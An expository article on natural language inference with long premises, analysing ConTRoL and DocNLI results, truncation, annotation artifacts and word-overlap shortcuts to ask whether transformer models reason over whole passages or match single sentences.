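# Passage length and accuracy in natural language inference: do transformer models reason over the passage or match single sentences?

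## Natural language inference, long premises and shortcuts

In natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, conflicts with it, or does neither. Researchers have published benchmarks for the task since 2005. They use it to test language understanding and as a component of other systems, for example to check whether a summary agrees with its source article.

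In the most widely used datasets, the premise is a single sentence. Around 2020, researchers began to build datasets whose premises are several paragraphs, a contract or a whole court opinion. On some of these, transformer models became less accurate as the premise grew. A model can fail on a long premise for several reasons, so these results may not support some researchers' inference that the models handle sentences but do not reason over passages.

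The three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Their working definitions come from the instructions to the crowd workers who wrote the largest datasets. As Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) summarize them in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, a hypothesis is entailed if it is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and contradictory if it is definitely not true. The standard is an ordinary reader's judgment, which is looser than formal proof. Some datasets merge neutral and contradiction into one "not entailed" label, which raises the score of random guessing from a third to a half when the labels are balanced.

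*Natural Language Inference in Context* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with a passage from ConTRoL, the paper's dataset of exam questions. In the passage, ten new television shows started in September: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news-magazine shows. By January only seven were still on the air, five of them sitcoms. The passage comes with three hypotheses.

One hypothesis is that at least one of the cancelled shows was an hour-long drama. Three shows were cancelled, and all five sitcoms survived, so the three came from the other five shows. Only two of those were news magazines, so at least one cancelled show was a drama, and the label is entailment. Reaching that label requires all three of the breakdown by type, the January total and the number of surviving sitcoms, which appear in different sentences. A system that looked for the single most similar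 sentence would choose the one that lists three hour-long dramas. That sentence doesn't mention cancellation, so the system would probably answer neutral, which is wrong.

Another hypothesis is that viewers prefer sitcoms to hour-long dramas. The passage gives no information about preferences, so the label is neutral. Matching single sentences gives the correct label here, because no sentence in the passage matches the hypothesis.

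The dataset's answer key labels the remaining hypothesis, that no hour-long drama was left on the air, a contradiction. Strictly, the label should be neutral, because the passage leaves the matter open: two of the surviving shows were not sitcoms, and both could have been news magazines. A one-sentence matcher would compare "three were hourlong dramas" with "no hour-long drama" and also answer contradiction. Scored against that key, a careful reader and a one-sentence matcher would each get two of the three answers right.

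### How long premises are

The television passage has 46 words, which is short for ConTRoL but long for the older datasets. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports the average premise length in SNLI and MultiNLI, the two most widely used collections, and in two sets of news articles used as premises for checking summaries. For legal texts, *LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) gives median lengths in tokens, the units of text that a model reads. One English word is about 1.3 tokens.

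| Dataset | Premise | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | photo captions | 14 words (mean) |
| MultiNLI | fiction, letters, telephone speech, reports | 22 words (mean) |
| ANLI | short paragraphs | about 54 words (mean) |
| ConTRoL | exam passages | 452 words (mean) |
| Summary-checking sets | news articles | 546 and 738 words (means) |
| ContractNLI | contracts | 2,019 tokens (median) |
| LawngNLI | US court opinions | 3,692 tokens (median) |

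A court opinion is about 200 times as long as a photo caption. Length can also vary widely within a dataset. Bruno and Roth found that the median premise in DocNLI, a large dataset built for document-level inference, is only 115 tokens long, while the longest tenth exceed 1,050. An overall score on such a dataset mostly reflects performance on short premises.

### How a BERT-type model labels a pair

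Many of the experiments on long premises used BERT or a closely related model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT as a general-purpose text encoder that researchers could adapt to a task such as NLI with a little extra training, known as fine-tuning.

A tokenizer splits the premise and hypothesis into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. The model's input is a single sequence made up of a classification marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. Each token is represented by the sum of three learned vectors, which encode which token it is, which of the two texts it belongs to, and its position in the sequence.

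The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer applies self-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are three matrices that the layer computes from the token vectors, and d is the width of the vectors in K. The product QKᵀ scores every token against every other token. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and each token's new vector is the average of the rows of V under those weights. Since the premise and hypothesis share one sequence, the new vector for a word in the hypothesis can include information from any word in the premise, and the vectors for words in one premise sentence can include information from a distant one. The design therefore allows a model to combine sentences, and if a model uses only one sentence at a time, that is a result of its training.

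After the last layer, a classifier takes as input only C, the final vector of the classification marker. It computes the probabilities of the three labels as the softmax of CWᵀ, where W is a weight matrix with one row per label. In the smaller BERT, C has 768 entries, so the classifier adds only 2,304 weights. Fine-tuning adjusts these and all the weights in the layers below.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens for the premise, hypothesis and markers together, because it learned position vectors only up to that point. Longer inputs also require much more computation, since the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. A text eight times as long has 64 times as many pairs. Even within the limit, Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT mostly on short inputs, using sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of the steps and full-length sequences for the rest.

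The usual way to handle an input over the model's limit is truncation, which according to *Attention over pre-trained Sentence Embeddings for Long Document Classification* (2023) means keeping the first 512 tokens and discarding the rest. Real documents usually exceed this limit. In *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025), 28,266 of 33,660 physicians' notes did, about 84%. A court opinion of median length has 3,692 tokens. If it is the premise, a 21-token hypothesis and three marker tokens leave room for 488 of them, so the model sees about 13% of the opinion. If the deciding paragraph is in the other 87%, neutral is the sensible answer for the text the model received, but it counts as an error under the answer key.

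Some systems avoid truncation by splitting the document into chunks and combining the results, or by retrieving the most relevant passages first. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) point out in *Longformer* that chunking can lose connections between chunks and that retrieval errors carry over into the next stage. Their encoder takes 4,096 tokens, because most tokens attend only to a window of neighbors while a few selected ones, such as the classification marker, attend to the whole text. Today's large language models generate their answers as text and rarely reach an input limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts up to 922,000 input tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a window of one million.

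### Three shortcuts

A model can also reach the right label through shortcuts that involve little inference. Three come up in discussions of long premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

#### Cues in the hypothesis alone

Crowd workers who must write three hypotheses for each premise tend to reuse the same strategies. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers often negated something to write a contradiction, added a purpose or a cause to write a neutral hypothesis, and replaced specific words with general ones (such as "dog" with "animal") to write an entailment. Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral. The researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts.

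To measure the effect, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy, called a hypothesis-only baseline, was 67% on SNLI and 52 to 54% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34% and 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) computed this baseline for ten datasets with a different model. On six of them, the model did better than always choosing the most common label. It scored 69% on SNLI. On one dataset about semantic roles it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that were also given the premises (80.6%).

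Two studies give evidence on whether full NLI models use these cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three pre-BERT NLI systems scored 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 73% on the hard part. That gap suggests reliance on artifacts, although the hard part may also contain more difficult inferences. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a test of BERT and two other transformers trained on full MultiNLI pairs. With the premise deleted at test time, all three scored between 35 and 36%, no better than always choosing the most common label. So cues in a dataset do not prove that a given model depends on them. These models may still use the cues, though, since an empty premise is unlike anything in their training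 and they may have fallen back on one label.

Hypothesis cues do not explain well why accuracy falls as premises get longer, because a model that ignored the premise would score the same on a caption and on a contract if the cues were equally common in both. The cues do determine how accurate a model can be without using the premise. On LawngNLI's court opinions, Bruno and Roth's best hypothesis-only model reached about 55% on three balanced labels, so a model whose accuracy falls toward 55% there may no longer be getting anything from the premise.

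#### Word overlap

The second shortcut does use the premise, but only as a collection of words or phrases. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Training on MultiNLI would teach them this rule, since 2,158 of its training examples with complete overlap are labelled entailment and 261 are not.

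Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rule is right on half of them. It covers three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before. For each version, the table gives an example on which it fails and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every cell.

| Rule: the premise entails | Example where the rule fails | BERT, label is entailment | BERT, label is not entailment |
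|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words | The judge called the lawyer → The lawyer called the judge | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. It got none right on pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the judge and the lawyer. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but unlike the model, crowd workers scored nearly equally on the two labels. They averaged 76%, and three trained linguists averaged 97%.

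McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MultiNLI's size. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. The architecture could therefore represent the distinction, but the original training data had too few examples to learn it from. It is less clear how far the improvement generalizes, since the new pairs came from the same templates as the test. On a separate set of high-overlap pairs built from comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the added training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. McCoy and colleagues suspect that this is because most HANS sentences are short. If so, what BERT learned from short sentences transferred poorly even to single sentences that were only somewhat longer.

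A premise of several thousand words will contain most of the words in almost any hypothesis on the same subject. A model that treats word overlap as a sign of entailment should therefore predict entailment too often as premises get longer. Overall accuracy cannot confirm this, because it does not distinguish between types of error.

#### Matching one premise sentence

The third shortcut is to find the premise sentence closest to the hypothesis and label the pair as if that sentence were the whole premise. This is the one that fails on the cancelled drama example. A model could use it without relying on artifacts or word overlap, and it might interpret each sentence correctly but never combine information from two of them.

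Datasets with short premises cannot reveal whether a model matches single sentences instead of reasoning over a passage. Mishra and colleagues count an average of 1.0 sentences per premise in SNLI and 1.1 in MultiNLI, so for nearly every example, the task is to judge a single sentence. They argue that models can solve such data with sentence-level knowledge, such as negation and quantifiers, and that models trained on it lack skills needed for longer texts, such as tracking who or what a later sentence refers to. This is plausible, and HANS gives it some support by analogy, because there too a model learned a rule that few of its training examples contradicted. But the HANS experiments concern word order within a sentence and do not show how a model treats a passage of twenty sentences. To test that, researchers have to change the passage itself, for instance by removing or shuffling its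 sentences.

### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

Liu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the ConTRoL dataset relies on passage-level rather than sentence-level reasoning, because their best model's accuracy fell from 65% on the shortest passages to 40% on the longest. If models match single sentences, and longer premises spread the evidence over more sentences, accuracy should fall with length. But other causes produce the same pattern, so the fall does not show that models match single sentences.

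Truncation alone can lower accuracy on long premises. Suppose a model labels 85% of examples correctly when the evidence is within its input limit, and answers neutral when the evidence is missing. Suppose also that the three labels are equally common, and that among long premises the evidence for half of the entailments and contradictions lies beyond the limit. The model would still label 85% of the neutral examples correctly, but only 42.5% of the others. Its overall accuracy on long premises would be about 57%, a fall of 28 points, even though it reasons just as well about the text it receives.

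Other explanations do not involve truncation. A model fine-tuned on captions may do badly on contracts because it has never trained on anything like them. Irrelevant paragraphs may draw the model's attention away from the relevant one, or length alone may lower accuracy even when the added text is not distracting. The questions may also differ, since an exam writer can ask more demanding questions about three pages than about three sentences.

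This last possibility separates the length of a premise from the number of places a reader must consult to settle the hypothesis. The television passage is short, but settling its hypothesis takes three sentences. One clause of a forty-page contract may settle a hypothesis about its termination date, and a model that matched single sentences would get that one right if it could find the clause. A plot of accuracy against length mixes the two kinds of case, in proportions that depend on who wrote the questions.

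## The ConTRoL exam passages: a fall from 65% to 40%

Liu and colleagues built ConTRoL from online practice tests for police recruitment, medical school admission and corporate hiring. In these tests, a candidate reads a passage and marks each statement about it as true, false or "cannot say". The researchers converted these answers into entailment, contradiction and neutral. They preferred exams to crowdsourcing because experts write the questions, whereas crowd workers tend to leave cues in the hypotheses.

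The dataset has 8,325 pairs on 1,970 passages, or about four hypotheses per passage. About half of the pairs (4,154) have a single-paragraph premise, averaging 148 words. The other 4,171 have premises of several paragraphs, averaging 757 words. Bruno and Roth measured the premises in tokens and found a median of 333. A quarter of the premises have at least 996 tokens, and a tenth at least 1,147.

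Liu and colleagues used about 80% of the pairs for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, which gave a test set of 804 pairs. Only 78% of the passages appear in the training set. Nearly all of them would appear there if the pairs had been assigned one by one, so Liu and colleagues seem to have kept all the hypotheses for a passage together. The test set therefore probably contains only about 190 passages, none of which the models saw during training.

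### Overall scores

The researchers fine-tuned several pre-trained models on ConTRoL. The best was BART, a transformer pre-trained to restore damaged text. They also tested three of the models with one of the two texts removed.

| | Both texts | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) | 45.90% | | |
| Longformer | 49.88% | 44.15% | 38.56% |
| BERT | 50.62% | 36.07% | 33.09% |
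| BART | 56.34% | 43.41% | 35.94% |
| BART with extra NLI training | 60.95% | | |
| People | 87.06% | | |

The extra training used SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI, which have much shorter premises. With that training alone, BART scored 45.02% on ConTRoL, and fine-tuning on ConTRoL then raised its score to 60.95%. The human score comes from four people with postgraduate education, who answered 300 randomly chosen test pairs. At least one of the four was right on 94.40% of the questions.

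BERT scores about 86% on MultiNLI, but that dataset differs from ConTRoL in more than its passages. MultiNLI has 393,000 training pairs, while ConTRoL has 6,719. ConTRoL's exam questions are also meant to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

Liu and colleagues compare their models' ConTRoL scores with random guessing among three labels, which gives 33%. If one label is more common than the others, this baseline is too low, because a model could beat it by always giving that label. Liu and colleagues do not state the label counts for the test set, but readers can work them out from the results for each label.

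The column headings in the ConTRoL paper's results table need correcting. They group precision, recall and F1 under each label, which gives BART a precision of 50.23%, a recall of 67.32% and an F1 of 49.12% on "entailment". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it has to lie between them. The models' numbers make sense if the first three columns are precision on each of the three labels, the next three recall and the last three F1.

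Recall is the share of a label's examples that the model got right, so the average of the recalls, weighted by the number of examples for each label, must equal the overall accuracy. This holds for every model in the table if the three labels have 242, 327 and 235 examples. BART, for instance, got 107, 206 and 140 of these right, which is 453 out of 804, or 56.34%.

A model that always chose the most common label would therefore score 327 out of 804, or 40.7%. If the columns follow the order of the headings, that label is neutral.

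Against this baseline, the hypothesis-only scores of 43 and 44% are low, and BERT's is worse than a constant answer. This supports the researchers' view that ConTRoL has few annotation artifacts better than their own comparison with random guessing does. The hypotheses average 12 words and every model could read them in full, so Longformer's longer context cannot explain why it did best without the premise, as the researchers suggest it does.

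The label counts also show that the benefit of extra NLI training came from the most common label. BART's correct answers rose by 50 on that label and fell by 13 on the other two combined. The retrained model chose the most common label 416 times, up from 306.

The low scores of the hypothesis-only models do not rule out a shortcut based on word overlap. Liu and colleagues report that premise and hypothesis share only 4 to 5.5% of their words, and infer that word matching would not work well. But if they measured the overlap relative to the premise, the figure mostly reflects the premise's length. Even if all 12 words of a typical hypothesis occurred in a premise of 452 words, they would make up less than 3% of it.

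### The fall with length

Liu and colleagues compared short and long premises in two ways. In the first, BERT scored 51.17% on single-paragraph premises and 40.30% on those with several paragraphs.

These two scores do not fit BERT's overall result. The two kinds of premise are about equally common, so a model with these scores should average about 46%, but BERT scored 50.62% overall (47.39% for its smaller version). The researchers write that they ran the experiments on the two kinds "separately", which may mean that they trained a separate model on each. If so, each model had only half of the training data, and the comparison does not show how a single model handles both kinds.

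For the second comparison, the researchers sorted the test pairs by premise length. BART's accuracy was 65% on premises shorter than 500 words and 40% on those longer than 3,000. They conclude from this that the dataset depends heavily on "passage-level reasoning ability, rather than sentence-level reasoning ability".

Their conclusion is about what the questions demand, and they do not claim that BART uses a sentence-level shortcut. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence for either claim. Long passages may be harder only because the deciding sentence is harder to find, and accuracy would fall on them whether a model combines sentences badly or not at all.

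BART's 40% on the longest premises is about what it would have scored by always giving the most common label, and is below its hypothesis-only score of 43.41%. Both baselines are for the whole test set, and the longest premises may have a different mix of labels. Still, there is no sign that BART got anything useful from the longest premises. A model that matched single sentences should score higher, because some questions about long passages depend on only one sentence. So the 40% looks more like a failure to use the passage at all than a result of matching single sentences.

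### How many premises are that long

Bruno and Roth report a 90th percentile premise length of 1,147 tokens, or about 880 words. Only about 80 of the 804 test pairs should have longer premises. A premise of 3,000 words has about 3,900 tokens, more than three times the 90th percentile, so even fewer pairs must have premises longer than that.

If there were 20 such pairs, they would come from only about five passages. An accuracy of 40% would mean 8 correct answers, and two more would raise accuracy to 50%. One unusually difficult passage could account for much of the drop from 65%.

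The unit may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues write "words", but 500 and 3,000 characters would divide the dataset into more usefully sized groups. Three thousand characters is about 500 words, and between a quarter and a half of the premises are longer than that. BART's overall score of 56.34% does not show which unit is correct. If the unit is characters, BART must have averaged at least 62% on all the premises below 3,000 characters, so its accuracy would have stayed nearly flat up to that length.

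The test file in tasksource's *ConTRoL-nli*, a copy of the released data, is 2.45 megabytes. That is about 3,000 bytes per pair, which is consistent with an average premise of 452 words. The file size doesn't show how many premises exceed 3,000 words, so the size of the longest group and the unit of the length axis are still unknown.

### How much of the passage BART could read

Liu and colleagues limited every model except Longformer to 512 tokens, which left room for about 490 tokens of the premise, or roughly 380 words. BART's input could therefore hold about half of an average multi-paragraph premise and an eighth of a 3,000-word one.

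The paper does not explain how the researchers shortened pairs longer than 512 tokens. Most software shortens the premise and leaves the hypothesis whole. But the hypothesis comes last in the input, so a program that dropped everything after the 512th token would have removed the hypothesis from every long example. BART would then have had to guess the label from the premise alone, a setting in which it scored 35.94%.

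If the length axis is in words, the position of the fall also suggests that truncation played a part. Between half and three quarters of the premises are shorter than 500 words. If BART got 65% of those right, it must have averaged between 30 and 48% on the rest to reach 56.34% overall. Most of the rest are far shorter than 3,000 words, so accuracy must have dropped steeply not far above 500 words, close to the length at which premises no longer fit into the input. If the axis is in characters, truncation explains less, since BART could read most of a 3,000-character premise.

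Longformer's result is the main evidence that truncation doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. Its input limit was 3,000 tokens, enough to fit more than 90% of the premises in full, yet it scored only 49.88%, slightly below BERT and well below BART. If missing text were the only problem, Longformer should have scored much higher.

Longformer differs from BERT and BART in more than its input limit, so a fairer comparison is with RoBERTa, whose weights Longformer's developers started from. Longformer got 401 answers right and RoBERTa 369, a gain of four percentage points. But RoBERTa's score is surprisingly low, since RoBERTa usually beats BERT. Two fine-tuning runs on fewer than 7,000 examples can also differ by several points by chance. To measure the effect of truncation, the researchers would have had to run Longformer twice, once with 512 tokens and once with 3,000.

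Longformer also gained little from the premise, scoring less than six points above its hypothesis-only result, whereas BART gained 13 points from a much shorter portion of the passage. Access to the whole passage was evidently not enough for Longformer to use it.

### What kinds of question the long passages carry

Liu and colleagues sorted the test questions by hand into five types of reasoning. Accuracy differs by more than 30 points between the easiest and hardest types, a wider gap than between the shortest and longest premises.

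| Type | What the reader has to do | Share of test pairs | BERT | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | track several mentions of the same person or thing | 26.0% | 74.64% | 74.92% |
| Analytical | apply a set of facts and rules to a new case | 12.8% | 67.96% | 69.65% |
| Temporal and mathematical | order events or calculate | 12.4% | 56.44% | 57.34% |
| Information integration | combine several paragraphs or documents | 32.6% | 40.07% | 43.39% |
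| Logical | evaluate an argument in ordinary language | 36.2% | 40.76% | 43.20% |

The shares add up to 120%, so some pairs must appear under more than one type, although the researchers write that they counted each pair only under its most significant type.

Information integration requires several paragraphs by definition, so these questions must be concentrated in the longer premises. The researchers note that this question type may be correlated with length. Accuracy could therefore fall because the mix of questions changes, even if length itself has no effect. Suppose that BART gets 75% of coreference questions and 43% of integration questions right at any length. If 70% of the questions on short premises were about coreference and the rest about integration, BART would score 65% there. If all the questions on long premises were about integration, it would score 43% there. These hypothetical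 scores are close to the published fall from 65% to 40%.

The short and long premises may also come from different exams. About 15% of the premises have between 996 and 1,147 tokens, a narrow band, and these may all come from one exam with a standard passage length. If so, comparing short and long premises partly means comparing exams with different authors and levels of difficulty.

The results by question type only partly fit the shortcut explanation. Models do badly on integration questions, which require combining paragraphs, as one would expect if they only matched single sentences. This is a stronger argument for the explanation than the one from length, because it concerns what the questions require. But coreference and analytical questions also seem to require several sentences, and BERT and BART got about 70 to 75% of them right. Logical questions are as hard for the models as integration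 questions, although some of them depend on a single argument.

The categories are also an uncertain guide to how many sentences a question needs. The preprint by Liu and colleagues includes two questions that BART got wrong, one of them an example of information integration. In a passage of about 130 words, gunmen rob "the only bank in Tuisdale", and the hypothesis is that the town's other bank gave customers emergency access to cash. BART answered neutral. The correct label is contradiction, and the phrase "the only bank" in the first sentence is enough to settle it, so the question does not require combining several sentences of the passage.

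The other question does require combining sentences. Anne, Josie and Tanya compete in tennis, swimming and javelin, and each wins one first, one second and one third prize. The hypothesis is that Josie was best with the javelin. The passage gives these clues:

- Tanya came first in swimming.
- Tanya's javelin prize was the same as Anne's swimming prize.
- Anne's javelin prize was the same as Josie's swimming prize.

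Since Tanya won the swimming, Anne and Josie took second and third place there. Tanya and Anne must then have taken second and third place in the javelin, so Josie came first and the hypothesis is entailed. BART again answered neutral. The researchers are also wrong when they write that the passage shows Josie was not the best. Together with the doubtful label in the television example, this suggests that ConTRoL's answer key contains errors, which would prevent even a careful reader from getting a perfect score.

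Both passages fit easily into BART's input, so truncation cannot explain either mistake. Even on premises under 500 words, BART's accuracy was 65%, compared with the human average of 87%. Much of the gap between BART and people therefore has nothing to do with premise length.

### Later models

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) have since tested two large language models on ConTRoL without fine-tuning them on the dataset. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* reports 58.45% for ChatGPT and 56.40% for GPT-4. Both did only slightly better than the smaller version of RoBERTa, which scored 48.76% after fine-tuning, and about as well as BART had done three years earlier.

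The long passages do not explain these scores, because ChatGPT did slightly better on them than on MultiNLI, where most premises are a single sentence. In the same evaluation, ChatGPT scored 55.40% on MultiNLI, GPT-4 scored 64.08%, and the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 90.02%. Part of the problem was that GPT-4 did not reliably produce one of the three labels. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how a particular dataset separates neutral from the other labels, which a brief instruction does not specify.

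Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have done much better. A later update to *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of twelve logical reasoning datasets, included DeepSeek R1, which was released in January 2025 and scored 78.37% on ConTRoL without fine-tuning. *GLoRE* says that only the logical reasoning questions were used, but it lists 805 pairs, the size of the full test set. If only the logical questions were used, the score should be compared with BART's 43.20% on that type, and the improvement is even larger.

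Some of this improvement could come from memorization, because the exam questions were available online and may have been in the training data. GLoRE discusses this risk for its whole collection. GPT-4 scored 72.25% on an older set of Chinese civil service questions and 58.49% on questions from 2022, a gap that could reflect either memorization or a change in the questions.

A similar test with different questions gave similar results. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2025 3,402 textual entailment questions from exams. The models scored between 75 and 84%, with DeepSeek R1 scoring highest. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate how well current models would do.

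The results for these later models give only one score for all of ConTRoL, not separate scores by premise length. DeepSeek R1's overall score still implies a minimum accuracy on the longer half. If the full test set was used and about half of its premises have several paragraphs, the model must have been right on at least about 57% of those, even if it got every single-paragraph premise right. BERT scored 40.30% on the multi-paragraph premises. The overall score gives no useful minimum for the few premises above 3,000 words, since a model could get all of them wrong and still reach 78%.

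## DocNLI: what happens at the model's input limit

ConTRoL has too few long premises to show where accuracy starts to fall. DocNLI is much larger, with 267,086 pairs in its test set alone. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found in *R²F* that about 30% of DocNLI pairs have more than 500 words and about 10% have more than 1,000.

### How Yin and colleagues built the pairs

*DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) combines data from five existing datasets. It keeps the pairs in ANLI unchanged, except that it merges the neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailed". It also uses Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as premises. The hypotheses for these paragraphs are SQuAD questions that an earlier team rewrote as statements, each containing a correct answer (entailed) or an incorrect one (not entailed).

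The other three sources, DUC2001, CNN/DailyMail and Curation, are collections of news articles with human-written summaries. An article and its summary make an entailed pair. These collections have no false summaries, so the researchers generated some by altering the real ones in three ways. One example starts from a report that Britain's Serious Fraud Office had dropped an investigation into three businessmen.

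- **Word replacement:** they hid eight verbs, nouns, names or numbers and let BERT fill the gaps. The result says that "the Serious financial Office" had launched the investigation.
- **Entity replacement:** they swapped five names, places or dates for others of the same type. The result mentions a "Petrofac-based oil consultancy The Serious Fraud Office".
- **Sentence replacement:** they removed one sentence and had a text generator, CTRL, write a new one. In the result, a spokesman will neither confirm nor deny that there was an inquiry.

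Yin and colleagues checked 200 of the false summaries by hand and found that none was true of its article. But a reader can tell that the first two examples above are false without seeing the article. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) also object that such replacements lack variety and don't resemble the factual errors that summarization systems make.

A hypothesis-only model could identify false summaries too, and did better than the researchers expected. They therefore added two kinds of pairs in which the premise is a false summary. In the first, the hypothesis is a false summary and the premise is the same text with an extra sentence, so the premise entails the hypothesis. In the second, the hypothesis is the real summary and the premise is a false version of it, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis. With these additions, real and false summaries each appear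 equally often under both labels in the training set.

DocNLI leaves the entailed additions out of its development and test sets because they were too easy. About half of the training pairs are entailed, but only 12% of the test pairs are.

### Overall scores

Yin and colleagues report F1 on the entailment label, for which precision is the share of a model's "entailed" answers that are right.

| | Input limit in tokens | F1 on the test set |
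|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 19.91 |
| Hypothesis only (RoBERTa) | 512 | 22.02 |
| Longformer-base | 1,300 | 44.42 |
| RoBERTa-large | 512 | 61.20 |

A system that answered "entailed" every time would have an F1 of 22.07, so the hypothesis-only model learned nothing useful, as the researchers intended when they added the pairs.

RoBERTa-large beat Longformer-base by 17 points while reading less than half as much text. This is only weak evidence that the extra text doesn't help, because RoBERTa-large has twice as many layers, and Yin and colleagues write that they lacked the computing power to look for better Longformer settings.

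Two later studies compared models of the same size. When Wang and colleagues retrained them, RoBERTa-base scored 55.41 and Longformer-base 43.39. RoBERTa-large scored 60.74, so size seems to explain only about five points of the original gap. The remaining 12 points depend on how the models are trained. When Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022, *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*) trained both base models for one pass over the data, with inputs cut to 512 tokens, RoBERTa scored 46.04 and Longformer 45.28.

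Longformer may also need the words of the hypothesis to attend to the whole text, a setting that was not part of that test. Qin and colleagues raised its F1 on a question-answering dataset from about 64 to 73 by letting the words of the question attend to the whole text, but they report no similar run for DocNLI.

### How little of the premise a model needs

Qin and colleagues also cut the inputs further, always keeping the hypothesis whole. RoBERTa-base scored 47.78 with 256 tokens and 48.96 with 128, slightly better than with 512. Hypotheses in the DocNLI test set average about 99 tokens, so a 128-token input leaves room for roughly 25 tokens of the premise, or about one sentence. Even then, the model scored more than twice as high as the hypothesis-only baseline.

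The way Yin and colleagues made the pairs suggests how a model could score well without checking any facts. In the test set, every false summary appears as a hypothesis labeled "not entailed". A real summary is labeled "entailed" when the premise is its article and "not entailed" when the premise is a false version of the summary. A false version usually opens with almost the same words as the real summary, so a model can often tell from one sentence of the premise which kind it is. It could then answer "entailed" whenever the hypothesis reads naturally and the premise is not a near copy of it. The hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect this shortcut, because the shortcut depends on both texts.

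Wang and colleagues found similar evidence. Their system judges each sentence of the hypothesis against five sentences selected from the premise. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 74.22 when it selected the premise sentences by word overlap and 70.98 when it selected them at random. Ordinary RoBERTa-base, reading the premise from the start, scored 71.96. On 100 pairs of more than 800 words, random selection included all the necessary evidence for only 17% of the hypothesis sentences.

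Wang and colleagues give two other reasons for the good result with random sentences. Many premises are so short that five sentences cover most of them. And "not entailed" is the right answer for a false statement even if the model hasn't found the sentence that contradicts it.

RoBERTa's errors also suggest that missing text is not its main problem on DocNLI. About three quarters of the entailed test pairs consist of a news article and its real summary. CNN/DailyMail articles in the training set average 766 words, about twice what fits into 512 tokens. If RoBERTa-large predicted "not entailed" whenever truncation removed the support for part of a summary, it would miss many of these pairs. But in Wang and colleagues' run, it missed only 5% of all entailed pairs. It may have learned to predict "entailed" even when some support is missing, because truncated articles with real summaries were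 also labeled "entailed" in training.

The F1 is low because RoBERTa-large labeled 17% of the non-entailed pairs as entailed, and non-entailed pairs outnumber entailed ones seven to one. With equal numbers of each, the model would have an F1 of about 90.

Some later papers report figures that look much higher because they use other metrics. *Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a micro F1 of 88.47, which is the same as accuracy when there are two exclusive labels. Always answering "not entailed" would score 87.60. On the entailment label, the large version of Wang and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 64.28, three points above the original RoBERTa-large.

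### Scores by length

When Yin and colleagues sorted the pairs by the combined length of premise and hypothesis, they found no clear change in F1 above 450 words. They attribute this to truncation, which leaves a RoBERTa model with the same amount of text from a 600-word pair as from a 900-word pair.

Truncation alone should make F1 keep falling as articles get longer, because more of the evidence lies beyond the input limit. F1 would stay flat if the evidence were nearly always near the beginning of the article, or if the model hardly used it. Both may be true of DocNLI.

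Wang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base and their own system both scored more than 10 points lower on the longer pairs than on the shorter ones. Scores could still be flat above 450 words if most of the drop happens below that length.

It is hard to say what causes such a fall, because pairs of different lengths come from different sources, as Qin and colleagues warn. Yin and colleagues give these ranges, in words:

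| Source | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 20–94 | 4–18 |
| SQuAD | 27–237 | 6–22 |
| DUC2001 | 124–879 | 80–100 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 247–652 | 40–50 |
| Curation | 229–842 | 64–279 |

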